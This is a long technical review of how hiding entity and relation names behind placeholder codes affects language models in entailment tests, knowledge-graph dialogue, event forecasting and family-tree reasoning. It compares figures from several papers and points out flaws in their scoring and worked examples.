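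Recall was lower with frequent names than with rare ones, and McKenna and colleagues also conclude from this that models become less capable of drawing new inferences about an entity as they train on more text about it. The false-affirmation rates don't support this conclusion, because they were lower with frequent names too, and accuracy differed by only about a point. Familiar names seem to have made the models answer "yes" less often, perhaps because a made-up claim about Helsinki is more likely to conflict with their training data than one about Sloterdijk.

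The drop in false affirmations doesn't carry over reliably to other text. On RTE-1, an older dataset with more complex sentences, GPT-3.5's rate, calculated the same way, was 23% both with names and with placeholders. With placeholders, PaLM's rate fell from 9% to 6%, while LLaMA's rose from 18% to 24%.

One result in the appendix looks better for blinding than McKenna and colleagues suggest. They repeated the Levy/Holt test on GPT-3.5 with an instruction to ignore whether statements were true, and judged that the instruction made little difference. But with placeholders, it cut false affirmations from 41% to 25%, while correct ones fell only from 76% to 69%. Accuracy was 72% with both, 68% with placeholders alone and 71% with the instruction alone. This is one old model on one dataset, but the combination seems worth trying on newer models.

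### What models use when they cannot recall

McKenna and colleagues also report a bias involving verbs rather than names. Models tend to predict entailment when the premise's verb phrase is rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. This shortcut often works because specific words are usually rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" entails "run" and is less common. The shortcut fails when a rare verb in the premise is paired with an unrelated common verb in the hypothesis.

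To measure this frequency bias, the researchers returned to the pairs with random premises and took word counts from Google's collection of scanned books. False affirmations were less common overall when placeholders replaced names. But they were 1.6 times as likely for LLaMA, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM when the premise was the rarer phrase as when it was the more common one. The difference was smaller with names visible. Apparently the models relied more on the verbs when they could not use memorized information about the entities.

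They also divided the ordinary Levy/Holt pairs by whether the model's memory of the hypothesis supported the correct answer. The score here is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect discrimination.

| Model | Memory right: names | Memory right: placeholders | Memory wrong: names | Memory wrong: placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 52.1 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 67.1 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
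| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 58.1 | 31.5 | 46.6 |

Hiding names helped when the model's memory was misleading, but made results worse when that memory was useful. Whether it helps overall therefore depends on how often the supplied facts conflict with what the model has learned. If a graph mostly agrees with the training text, as Freebase does, hiding names can lower the score even while reducing the bias.

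GPT-3.5's remaining gap of 48 points is hard to explain by recall. With placeholders, the model recognised only two hypotheses as attested, so it could no longer look up the facts by name. But "Location X exports food Y" is still a believable sentence, and a model may affirm it for that reason. Removing this influence too would require hiding the verb, which in a graph is the relation.

### Newer models and attempted remedies

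Two years later, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, still described attestation bias as a cause of hallucination in language models. To reduce this bias, they fine-tune a model on entailments that are logically valid but counterfactual, so that remembering real facts does not help the model judge them.

A follow-up, *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025), reports that this training improved inference and reduced hallucinations, but suggests that the models partly learned the other shortcut, which relies on word frequency. The study tested four models before and after the training. When word frequency pointed to the right verdict, scores rose by 1 to 18 points. When it pointed to the wrong one, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.6. The training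 examples follow the frequency pattern, so making their facts counterfactual could not stop a model from learning it.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the bias in place and tries to exploit it. Its method has the model rewrite the premise with details attested in its training text, then combines the model's verdicts on the rewritten versions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes the more drastic approach of keeping names out of the training text.

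A 2026 competition tested a related problem, the content effect, in which an argument's believability influences the verdict on its logic. The entries had to judge syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and three terms. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters for its terms, such as "All B are A". Accuracy rose from 92.10% to 98.95%, and the bias score fell from 10.63 to 2.13. When the model only rewrote the arguments and ordinary code judged their validity, accuracy on the English arguments reached 100% and the bias score was zero.

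These results are encouraging, but the rewriting simplified the sentences as well as hiding the terms, so the gain does not measure the effect of blinding alone. The notation also mattered a great deal, since one of the other formats lowered accuracy to 77.48%. The test is also small, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that its data and measures may not reliably separate a content effect from statistical noise.

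Code can only check the rewritten argument, so an error in the rewriting can make the result wrong. In a worked example, Muhamad and colleagues assign A to animals, B to felines and C to cats, but then write the conclusion "All cats are animals" as "All C are B", which means "All cats are felines". LARK avoids this problem only because its queries are already in logical form.

### Dialogue grounded in a knowledge graph

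A chatbot has more room to bring in outside facts than a model that only has to answer "yes" or "no" in an entailment test. In *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025) gave models a conversation and a few relevant triples, and asked for a reply of two or three sentences that used the triples. The conversations come from OpenDialKG, a dataset of people chatting about subjects such as films and books, which provides about 37,000 turns with matching triples.

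Another language model, QwQ-32B, anonymised the conversation and the triples. It listed every entity in them, gave each a code that shows its type, and replaced the names with the codes. In the example in its instructions, the film *Iron Man* becomes F1, Robert Downey Jr. becomes P1 and the triple linking them becomes (F1, starred_actors, P1). A language model can recognise that "RDJ" is Robert Downey Jr., which a simple search for names would miss. The blinding is partial because entity types and relation names stay visible.

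The Knowledge Attachment Test then checks whether the reply uses the supplied fact. It removes one entity from the triple, leaving (F1, starred_actors, X), and prompts DeepSeek-R1-32B to extract the words in the reply that fill the gap. An F1 score measures how far those words overlap with the missing entity. If the reply contains the right code, the score is 100. If nothing in the reply fits, DeepSeek-R1-32B should report that the question has no answer.

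The table gives attachment per turn, along with naturalness and coherence as rated by UniEval, an automatic evaluator. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Attachment: names | Attachment: codes | Naturalness: names | Naturalness: codes | Coherence: names | Coherence: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76.04 | 76.37 | 92.36 | 88.89 | 98.59 | 97.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.38 | 83.86 | 92.89 | 90.12 | 98.85 | 98.42 |
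| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 84.84 | 89.19 | 93.71 | 91.50 | 98.37 | 98.09 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.87 | 88.91 | 93.01 | 93.44 | 99.32 | 99.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 85.56 | 89.75 | 94.83 | 92.90 | 99.02 | 98.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.57 | 90.14 | 89.90 | 88.54 | 99.50 | 99.44 |
| QwQ 32B | 85.21 | 91.20 | 92.48 | 93.62 | 97.98 | 98.70 |

Attachment rose in all seven models. The two smallest models gained 0.33 and 1.48 points, and the larger ones gained between 3.57 and 5.99. Averaging by conversation instead of by turn gives similar gains, from 0.61 to 6.19. Sheikhi and colleagues report no significance tests or error bars. With so many turns, a gain of four or five points is unlikely to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1 7B's gain of 0.33 could easily be noise.

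A longer prompt that told the DeepSeek models to use only facts the triples directly support also helped. With names visible, it raised attachment by 3.07 points in the 7B model, far more than the codes did. In the 14B and 32B models, its gain was about half that of the codes. Adding codes to the longer prompt raised attachment by a further 1.34 points in the 7B model, 2.85 in the 14B and 3.04 in the 32B. Codes therefore still help a model that has clear instructions, but comparing them with a weak prompt overstates their benefit.

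Sheikhi and colleagues also tested a dataset drawn half from the named version and half from the anonymised one. The two larger DeepSeek models scored between their named and anonymised results, as one would expect from such a mixture. The researchers take this as evidence that the method works even with a weaker anonymiser, but a weak anonymiser would hide some names within a conversation and leave others visible, which this experiment doesn't test. The 7B model scored 0.73 points lower on the mixture than with names, a larger change than its gain from full anonymisation.

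Anonymisation errors could greatly reduce scores. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* used a tool that finds about 91% of the sensitive terms it should replace. In RGB, a test of answering from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 after anonymisation, and the other four models' scores also fell sharply. The average RGB input mentions entities 79 times, so the tool would probably miss several, and a name that appears as a code in one passage and in full in another no longer links the two. Missed names may not fully explain the drop, because scores barely fell on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with 67 entity mentions per input. However, MuSR inputs have only about nine distinct entities, compared with 35 in RGB.

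In the same experiments, GPT-4o mini did better on MuSR when different entities had different codes. It scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 when every city became "[CITY]", and 0.52 when every entity became the same blank.

### How much of the attachment gain is real?

Some of the gain in the dialogue experiment may come from the scoring. In the example that Sheikhi and colleagues gave their anonymiser, one entity is named "Zodiac (Crime Fiction Film)". A natural reply would call the film *Zodiac*, which matches one word out of four and gets an F1 of 40, even though the reply uses the right fact. Similarly, "RDJ" for Robert Downey Jr. would score zero. If the film is called F2 instead, a correct reply contains the whole entity and scores 100.

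Another error favours the named version. To test the extracting model, Sheikhi and colleagues wrote sentences such as "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database" and asked who wrote *Game of Thrones*. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, so the model should report that there is none. It did so in 78.92% of cases and picked out an entity in the rest. It may have relied on its own memory of who wrote what, which codes would prevent. Such errors would inflate the scores with names and make the benefit of codes look smaller. Without a check by human readers, it is hard to say which error matters more.

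Sheikhi and colleagues also write that the test reports F1 only for cases it classifies as answerable. If they applied this rule to the main results, replies that ignored the triple were left out of the average when they should have lowered it. The paper does not give the number of such replies for either version, so a model could seem more attached because more of its bad replies were left out.

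It is also unclear how much hiding names reduces quality. Naturalness fell by up to 3.47 points, but rose for Qwen2.5 14B and QwQ. Coherence fell by less than a point in six models and rose in QwQ. Sheikhi and colleagues describe no step that puts the names back before rating, and a sentence about P1 and F2 reads oddly regardless of its content, so using a program to restore the names might reverse some of the loss. QwQ may have improved because it had rewritten the anonymised conversations and was replying to its own prose.

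A second measure of quality gave the opposite result. Sheikhi and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-32B to choose between the named and coded replies of the three DeepSeek models. It preferred the coded reply by 41% to 36% for the 7B model, 34% to 27% for the 14B and 37% to 29% for the 32B, and called the rest ties. The judge could see which reply had codes, and for the 32B model it was judging its own output.

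Anonymising the data took 12 hours on four graphics processors, while generating the replies took 2.3. A system that starts from a graph could avoid most of the anonymising work, because the graph's entities already have unique identifiers and only the user's words would need a language model to anonymise them.

### Fewer unsupported answers, or different ones?

The entailment test counts false affirmations, which are unsupported answers, whereas the Knowledge Attachment Test counts supported ones. In the Knowledge Attachment Test, a reply that names the right actor and then invents his next film gets a full score. A reply that ignores the triple and makes no factual claim scores zero or is excluded from the average.

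On Levy/Holt, hiding names produced fewer unsupported answers, though largely because the models said "yes" less often, and the remaining errors depended more on the verbs. Sheikhi and colleagues show that models used the fact they were given more often, but not that they added fewer facts of their own. Their one detailed example points that way, since a model assumed that Julia Roberts was Tom Hanks's wife when names were visible, but not when codes replaced them.

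In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, four of five models scored higher after anonymisation on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini, the exception, fell from 0.61 to 0.60. But TruthfulQA checks answers against real-world facts rather than supplied ones, so a model could score higher and still give answers that a graph doesn't support as often as before.

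Counting unsupported claims in dialogue would require splitting each reply into statements and checking each one against the triples and the earlier conversation. A program that only looked for unfamiliar codes would miss a reply that links two familiar codes by a relation that no triple contains.

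## Forecasting events from numbered facts

The supplied facts settled the answer in the entailment and dialogue tests, but they cannot in forecasting, because the model has to predict an event later than those facts. Names also pose a more specific risk here, because researchers usually test forecasts on past events, and a model that recognises the people and places may remember what happened.

In a temporal knowledge graph, every triple has a date. Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, gave language models a list of dated facts from such a graph, followed by the start of the next fact, and had them predict the missing entity. The models had not been trained on the task. The researchers tested them with names and with numbers in place of the names, and concluded that prior knowledge of the names is unnecessary.

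### One prompt in two versions

This example comes from their paper, with its square brackets changed to round ones. The facts are about Cabo Delgado in Mozambique and come from ACLED, a project that records armed conflict.

| With names | With numbers |
|---|---|
| 568: (Islamist Militia (Mozambique), Violence against civilians, 1. Nacate) | 568: (0, 4, 1. 55) |
| 568: (Islamist Militia (Mozambique), Violence against civilians, 3. Meluco) | 568: (0, 4, 3. 10) |
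| 568: (Islamist Militia (Mozambique), Battles, 2. Namatil) | 568: (0, 1, 2. 36) |
| 569: (Islamist Militia (Mozambique), Battles, 0. Limala) | 569: (0, 1, 0. 54) |
| 570: (Islamist Militia (Mozambique), Battles, 4. Muatide) | 570: (0, 1, 4. 53) |
| 571: (Islamist Militia (Mozambique), Battles, | 571: (0, 1, |

Each line begins with a count of days. On the right, the militia is 0, "Battles" is 1 and Muatide is 53, so numbers replace both entity and relation names, as in LARK. The same number can stand for an entity, a relation or a label, and only its position shows which.

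The number before the full stop labels the possible answer and appears in both versions. The model continues the text after the last comma, so its next token should be a label. If it writes 4, it is forecasting a battle at Muatide.

Lee and colleagues use labels because each label is a single token, while a name such as Muatide may take several, which makes its probability awkward to compare with that of a shorter name. They take the model's 100 most probable next tokens, keep those that are labels, and rank the corresponding entities by probability. If the correct label is not among the 100 tokens, the answer counts as wrong.

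### When a tokeniser splits numbers into digits

This ranking works only if the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps a label such as 12 as a single token. GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX share a tokeniser that does this for common numbers. LLaMA's tokeniser splits every number into digits, so the labels 1, 12 and 13 all begin with the same token.

Suppose the model gives the first digit "1" a probability of 0.5 and "4" a probability of 0.3, and no other label begins with 4. After "1", the probabilities are 0.2 for a full stop, 0.7 for "2" and 0.1 for "3". Multiplying along each path gives 0.35 for label 12, 0.30 for label 4, 0.10 for label 1 and 0.05 for label 13. Ranking by first digit would put label 1 first instead of third. Scoring whole labels, including the full stop that ends them, fixes this but takes more computation. Lee and colleagues report that models with tokenisers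 that split numbers into digits did worse than others of the same size.

Tokenization also splits the identifiers. One dataset has 23,033 entities, so many of its codes become five separate digits, and unrelated entities share most of their tokens. This may make a numbered prompt harder for the model to read, apart from any knowledge lost by removing names. Codes made from short, distinct tokens would avoid this problem.

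### Names against numbers

For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues report that Hits@1 (the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer is correct) differed by only about 0.4 points on average between the two versions, though the difference varies across their full results. The table shows Hits@1 when the history contains past facts with the same subject as the question, and when it contains only those that also share the question's relation.

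| Dataset | Same subject: numbers | Same subject: names | Same subject and relation: numbers | Same subject and relation: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| WIKI | 61.0 | 60.7 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| ICEWS14 | 29.3 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| ICEWS18 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| ACLED | 36.4 | 29.3 | 33.1 | 27.7 |

YAGO and WIKI hold general facts by year, while the two ICEWS datasets hold political events by day. The paper also tests two more kinds of history, making 20 comparisons. Numbers did better than names in 17 of them, and their average lead was 1.2 points rather than 0.4. Much of that lead comes from ACLED, which has only 222 test facts, so a few answers can change its score considerably. GPT-J was released before ACLED's test period began in October 2021, so its training data could not have included those outcomes, and it probably contained little about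 most of the villages named.

A harder test added the model's own forecasts to the history instead of the true events. Names then scored about 0.2 points higher than identifiers on average. For GPT-J, names made no consistent difference.

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, by contrast, did better with names on ICEWS14, scoring 18.58% compared with 16.15% with numbers, a relative gain of 15%. Lee and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions make better use of what words mean. But both scores are lower than simple counting achieves on the same dataset, so the model may have struggled with the format, and names may have helped mainly by making the prompt easier to understand.

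### What a model can get from the pattern

Lee and colleagues compared the numbered prompts with two simple rules. The frequency rule picks the entity that occurs most often in the supplied history, and the recency rule picks the most recent one. On ICEWS14, frequency scores 24.3% and recency 22.8%. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scores 32.4% with numbers alone. TLogic, the best of the methods trained on this data, scores 33.2%.

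The model's lead of 8.1 points over frequency can hardly come from knowledge of the entities, since it saw none of their names. Part of it comes from the order of events. Removing the day counts lowered the score, and shuffling the facts tended to lower it further. (It is just possible that the model had seen a numbered copy of the dataset in training, because forecasting programs often store these graphs as numbers. Drawing new random codes would rule this out.)

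In the paper's appendix, the recency rule scores 88.6% on YAGO and GPT-NeoX scores 78.7%. This contradicts the introduction, which says that language models beat the better of the two rules on every dataset. YAGO repeats a lasting fact each year, so the recency rule, which copies the latest answer, is usually right.

Repeated facts make all these benchmarks easier than they look. In *TKGB*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that ignores time and predicts the entities that have most often occurred with the subject and relation. On average, its score for ranking the right answer in the top ten was 81.2% of the best model's. For 43.1% of the test questions in ICEWS14, only one to ten entities had filled the gap before.

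### Is prior knowledge unnecessary?

The experiments show that a model can score well on these benchmarks without knowing what anything is called, but they don't establish the broader claim that names add nothing, partly because names could do little to improve predictions in this set-up.

Only entities in the supplied history have labels, so the model cannot predict a new one. Suppose the militia attacks a village that is not in the history. A model trained on text about the region might guess a village near the last attack, but it could not choose this one because the village has no label. Even when the village has a label, the model has to express what it learned in training through an arbitrary number.

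Questions that can be answered by repeating past facts also largely determine the average. On ICEWS14, TLogic's first answer is correct for 75.2% of the questions whose answer comes from a set of at most ten past candidates, and for 16.2% of the rest. If names help anywhere, it is probably on the remaining questions, but Lee and colleagues don't report results for those separately. Names could also lead the model to the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

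The base models are also old now, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power kept them to small open models. The one stronger model they tried did better with names, though on a single dataset.

### A larger loss with Mixtral

In *Chain-of-History Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model. The model first picks the 30 most useful of 100 facts about the subject. The program then adds facts about the entities in those 30, and the model ranks its answers by likelihood. The numbered version replaces the names of entities and relations with numbers.

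| Dataset | First answer correct: names | First answer correct: numbers | Correct answer in first ten: names | Correct answer in first ten: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 24.20 | 17.00 | 51.21 | 48.18 |
| ICEWS18 | 16.81 | 13.81 | 42.68 | 38.39 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 25.61 | 23.21 | 59.58 | 51.62 |

Replacing names with numbers lowered every score. On ICEWS14, the share of correct first answers fell by 30%, but the right entity was among the first ten answers almost as often, so names seem to have helped mainly in choosing among plausible candidates. For ICEWS05-15, the paper's main results list a score of 27.72 with names, which would make the loss there larger. These scores can't be compared with Lee and colleagues' because the two papers treat questions with several correct answers differently.

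Xia and colleagues attribute the loss to the model no longer being able to apply general knowledge of what the words mean. In one of their examples, the model must forecast whom the Saudi army will use force against, and the answer is "Armed_Rebel_(Yemen)". The name shows that this entity is a rebel group and is connected to another entity, "Yemen". Replacing the names with numbers hides that connection. A model can use this information without remembering the war, and an experimenter could restore it by adding a type label and a triple for the country. Relation names also help with forecasting, since air strikes suggest further fighting. Losing relation names affects deduction too.

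Some of the loss may come from the codes themselves, because Mixtral's tokeniser splits numbers into digits. Names also had more uses in this task than in Lee and colleagues' experiment, since the model had to judge which past events were relevant and could write its answers as names.

Access to names does not guarantee that a better model will forecast better. In *Chain of History*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 prompts with names for 1,000 questions from each dataset. On ICEWS14, its first answer was correct for 26.6% of the questions. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which they had trained on the task, reached 33.8% on the full test set. They did not test numbers in place of names.

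### Remembering the outcome

ICEWS14 covers events of 2014, which the training text of any recent model describes at length. A model could therefore score better with names because it has memorized what happened. Xia and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing dates with day counts. They also prompted Mixtral to identify facts it had already learned, and removed those facts (between 3.9% and 5.9%) from the test.

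Neither precaution is complete. In one of their examples, Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, consults John Kerry, and the names place the event within a few years even without a date. A model's knowledge can also influence its forecast even when questioning the model doesn't reveal that knowledge.

There is some evidence that models rarely recall individual events. *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 got only 5.2% of ICEWS14 questions right at the first attempt when queried directly with real dates. The paper attributes the low score to the many similar events in the data. But a model that doesn't remember the exact event could still benefit from knowing how a conflict developed, because that would favour some answers over others.

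Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Without the instruction, models did much better on questions resolved before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap overall and 33% for politics, the subject of the ICEWS data. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning had larger remaining gaps, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned events from 2023 or later.

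The later questions might simply have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen.

Replacing names with codes addresses this problem more directly than an instruction does, but it makes a lower score hard to interpret. The codes may have kept the model from recalling the outcome, or they may have removed information that an honest forecaster would use. Testing on events after the end of training distinguishes these explanations, because the model has no outcome to recall.

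Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, ran such a test on company earnings calls instead of graphs. GPT-4o-mini predicted cuts in credit ratings better from the original transcripts than from anonymised ones, even when the calls took place after its training ended. The masking removed figures as well as names, and keeping either the figures or the names of companies and people recovered much of the loss. So anonymisation removes at least some information that is useful for forecasting. Wu and colleagues give the example of a layoff of 10,000 employees, which may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company.

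The data for a similar test on event graphs now exist. Zhang and colleagues built test sets from news events between 28 August and 27 September 2026. The models had to predict both the relation and the other entity for a given subject. G2S, a method that uses a language model, found 22.1% of the actual events within its first 100 guesses on average, and INFER, which learns rules from the graph, found 19.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that G2S's use of meaning carries over better to new events, but the two methods differ in much more than their access to names. Running G2S on the same events with names and then with codes would test the effect of names more directly.

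## Family trees and rule puzzles: the cost of hiding relation names

GPT-J forecast events about as well from numbers as from names. But deduction needs rules, and relation names imply rules, so hiding the names should reduce accuracy more there. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested this on invented family trees in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. They wrote every rule into the prompt, so renaming the relations did not change the correct answers. GPT-4 judged 91.1% of statements correctly with relation names and 67.6% with codes. Guessing would score about 50%.

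### One family, three kinds of reasoning

Suppose Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother. Deduction means applying a known rule to known facts. Since a mother's sister is an aunt, Lisa is Bob's aunt. Induction means inferring the rule from examples, such as concluding that a mother's sister is an aunt after seeing many families with the aunts marked. Abduction means inferring a possible explanation for an observation. If Lisa is Bob's aunt, the explanation may be that she is Alice's sister and Alice is his mother.

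A deduction problem looks like this in the two versions, where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies":

| | With relation names | With relation codes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Lisa is Alice's sister. Alice is Bob's mother. | r1(Lisa, Alice), r2(Alice, Bob) |
| Rule | If x is y's sister and y is z's mother, then x is z's aunt. | r1(x, y) ∧ r2(y, z) → r3(x, z) |
| True or false? | Lisa is Bob's aunt. | r3(Lisa, Bob) |

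The facts in the actual data record only who is whose parent and who is male or female, so the rules are longer. Each of the ten trees has 26 people and rules for 28 relations, ranging from father to cousin's daughter. Tang and colleagues took 300 true statements from each tree and made 300 false ones by swapping in a random person.

For induction, the model saw the facts, examples of one relation, and a rule with blanks, each of which had two possible fillings. For abduction, it had to pick the rule and the facts that explain a statement, and its choice had to match a correct proof exactly. These are GPT-4's scores in per cent, beside those of conventional logic programs:

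| Task | Prompt | Names | Codes | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Direct answer | 79.2 | 68.8 | 100 |
| Deduction | Step by step | 86.2 | 71.1 | 100 |
| Deduction | Worked examples | 91.1 | 67.6 | 100 |
| Induction | Direct answer | 52.5 | 9.3 | 57.1 |
| Induction | Step by step | 53.9 | 8.9 | 57.1 |
| Abduction | Direct answer | 27.3 | 25.0 | 100 |
| Abduction | Step by step | 33.4 | 31.2 | 100 |
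| Abduction | Worked examples | 69.2 | 44.2 | 100 |

How much scores drop when codes replace relation names depends a good deal on the prompt. In deduction, the drop ranges from 10.4 points for direct answers to 23.5 points with worked examples, which raised scores when the names were visible and slightly lowered them when the names were hidden. With the best prompt for each version, the scores are 91.1 with names and 71.1 with codes.

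The worked examples may be partly to blame, because a language model wrote their explanations and some are wrong. In the first example Tang and colleagues print, the rule requires Thomas to be Amelie's parent, but the fact given to support it is that Amelie is Thomas's parent. A reader might notice the mistake when the relation is called "parent", but the identifier r3 doesn't show which way the relation should run. Better examples might not have helped, though. On one tree, explanations written by hand lowered ChatGPT's score from 55.6% to 40.7%.

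In abduction, the 25-point gap between names and codes appears only with worked examples. Without them, long lists of facts seem to have lowered scores in both versions, since on smaller trees of about 12 people, GPT-4 working step by step scored 59.8% with names and 46.7% with codes. The evidence for ChatGPT is unclear because the main results show 21.8% with names and 18.2% with codes, but the appendix scores for individual trees average 9.8% in both versions.

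### Rules the model already knew

Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules from the prompts that used relation names. GPT-4's deduction score barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.4%, and ChatGPT's fell from 71.8% to 70.1%. (These figures appear to come from the first of the ten trees, which would explain why GPT-4 starts at 90.0% here and not at 91.1%.) GPT-4 evidently did not need a rule defining "aunt" when the prompt used the word. When the prompt contained only codes, it had to use the rules provided, and it often failed to.

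Supplying the rules could even lower accuracy. When the prompt contained only the facts relevant to each statement, ChatGPT scored 72.7% with the rules and 78.2% without them. In one example, Emilia is the parent of Alina, who is the parent of Lea. Without the rules, ChatGPT correctly concluded that Lea is Emilia's granddaughter. When given the rule for "granddaughter", it wrongly stated that Emilia was not the parent of Lea's parent.

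So the score of 91.1% mostly reflects GPT-4's knowledge of family vocabulary, and is little evidence of how well it follows the rules it is given. The score with codes better indicates how the model would handle rules it hasn't seen before, such as those of a company's private graph.

When a model supplies its own rules, its answers are also, strictly speaking, unsupported, since the granddaughter answer does not follow from the triples alone. This is harmless with families, but it would matter in a graph that uses a familiar word in an unusual way, such as one where "parent" means a legal guardian.

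Some of the rules also rely on the reader's common sense. As printed, the rule for "brother" requires that A is male and that A and C share a parent, but not that A and C are different people, so every man with a listed parent counts as his own brother. A model can correct this if it sees the word "brother", but not if it sees only r3. The omission can have affected few of the test statements, because a random swap rarely pairs someone with himself.

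### Why induction suffered most

With codes in place of relation names, GPT-4 completed two or three of the 28 rules (8.9%). Tang and colleagues estimate that a guesser would succeed one time in 28, but each blank has only two possible answers, so a guesser should complete a short rule such as "father" about a quarter of the time. GPT-4's score may therefore be no better than chance.

Another table lists 21.4% for the same model and prompt, but that is GPT-4's score on the first tree alone. It scored between 3.6% and 17.9% on the other nine trees, and its average across all ten is 8.9%.

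Tang and colleagues report in the appendix that ChatGPT's induction score on the first tree rose from 7.1% to 67.9% when they removed the irrelevant facts from the coded prompts. That is far above the 25.0% it reached on the same tree with names and all the facts. ChatGPT could complete a rule written in codes once someone had picked out the relevant facts. With names visible, it could often skip that search because it already knew the rule. Removing irrelevant facts helped deduction much less, raising the score from 56.1% to 59.5% with step-by-step prompting.

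In graph systems that retrieve facts before calling a model, a good retriever might recover much of the induction performance lost by using codes. However, the people in this test probably selected facts better than most programs could.

### Entity names, random letters and notation

The main experiment left people's names visible. In a side test on one tree, Tang and colleagues hid each kind of name separately. Each cell shows ChatGPT's deduction score for direct answers, then for step-by-step answers:

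| | Relation names | Relation codes |
|---|---|---|
| **People's names** | 69.3 / 66.1 | 54.5 / 54.5 |
| **People's codes** | 63.6 / 58.9 | 57.5 / 55.6 |

Hiding relation names lowered scores by 12 to 15 points. Hiding people's names as well made little difference, but scores were already so close to 50% that they had little room to fall further. When relation names stayed visible, hiding people's names lowered scores by 6 or 7 points.

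That second loss is odd because these families are invented, so the model could not recall anything about them. Perhaps the names helped ChatGPT tell 26 people apart. First names also hint at gender, so a model that reads "Alice" doesn't need to look up whether she is female. An invented but ordinary first name would still give that hint.

The form of the relation codes also made a small difference. Scores were 1.7 to 2.6 points lower with strings of four to eight random letters than with codes such as r1 and r2 under three of the four prompts, and 0.6 points higher under the fourth. With 600 statements, differences of that size could be due to chance.

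Replacing relation names with codes protects against recall only if the model treats the codes as arbitrary labels. ChatGPT's explanations, more than its scores, show that it sometimes read meaning into them. It read "ntoea" as "not outgoing" and "yufevh" as friendship, then reasoned about a group of friends who trusted or envied one another. When the codes were short fragments of words, it took "atis" to mean an artist and rejected a statement containing "icers" because David was not an ice skater.

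For *QSTRBench*, a test of reasoning about space and time, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) generated seven-letter nonsense words from the letter patterns of *Pride and Prejudice*. They discarded any word that a single changed, added or missing letter would turn into a real one. A plain identifier such as r1 avoids resembling a real word with less work.

Tang and colleagues changed the notation along with the names, writing the named problems in English and the coded ones in logical notation because each version scored better that way. This is fair to both versions, but the gap then measures two changes at once. For ChatGPT's direct answers on one tree, the gap was 16.7 points with the mixed formats, 8.8 with logical notation in both versions, and 20.3 with English in both. English sentences such as "Alice is r1 of Bob" seem especially hard to use. Tang and colleagues give no such comparison for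 GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of its 23.5-point gap comes from notation.

### When names are irrelevant or misleading

Tang and colleagues also used ProofWriter, an older set of puzzles in which names bring no useful knowledge. A typical rule is that anyone who is round likes the squirrel. They replaced nouns and adjectives with identifiers but left verbs such as "likes" and "needs" visible, so "Anne is kind" became "e1 is e2". The puzzles therefore do not test the effect of hiding relation names.

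ChatGPT did about equally well in both versions when it answered directly, scoring 69.0% with names and 69.1% with codes on the easiest puzzles. When it worked step by step, it scored lower with names than with codes, by 3.6 to 4.9 points on most levels and by 7.7 on the hardest. Tang and colleagues suggest that strange sentences about squirrels and dogs distract a model that has to write them out. Scores in both versions fell well below 50% on the harder puzzles, because ChatGPT increasingly answered that the matter could not be determined.

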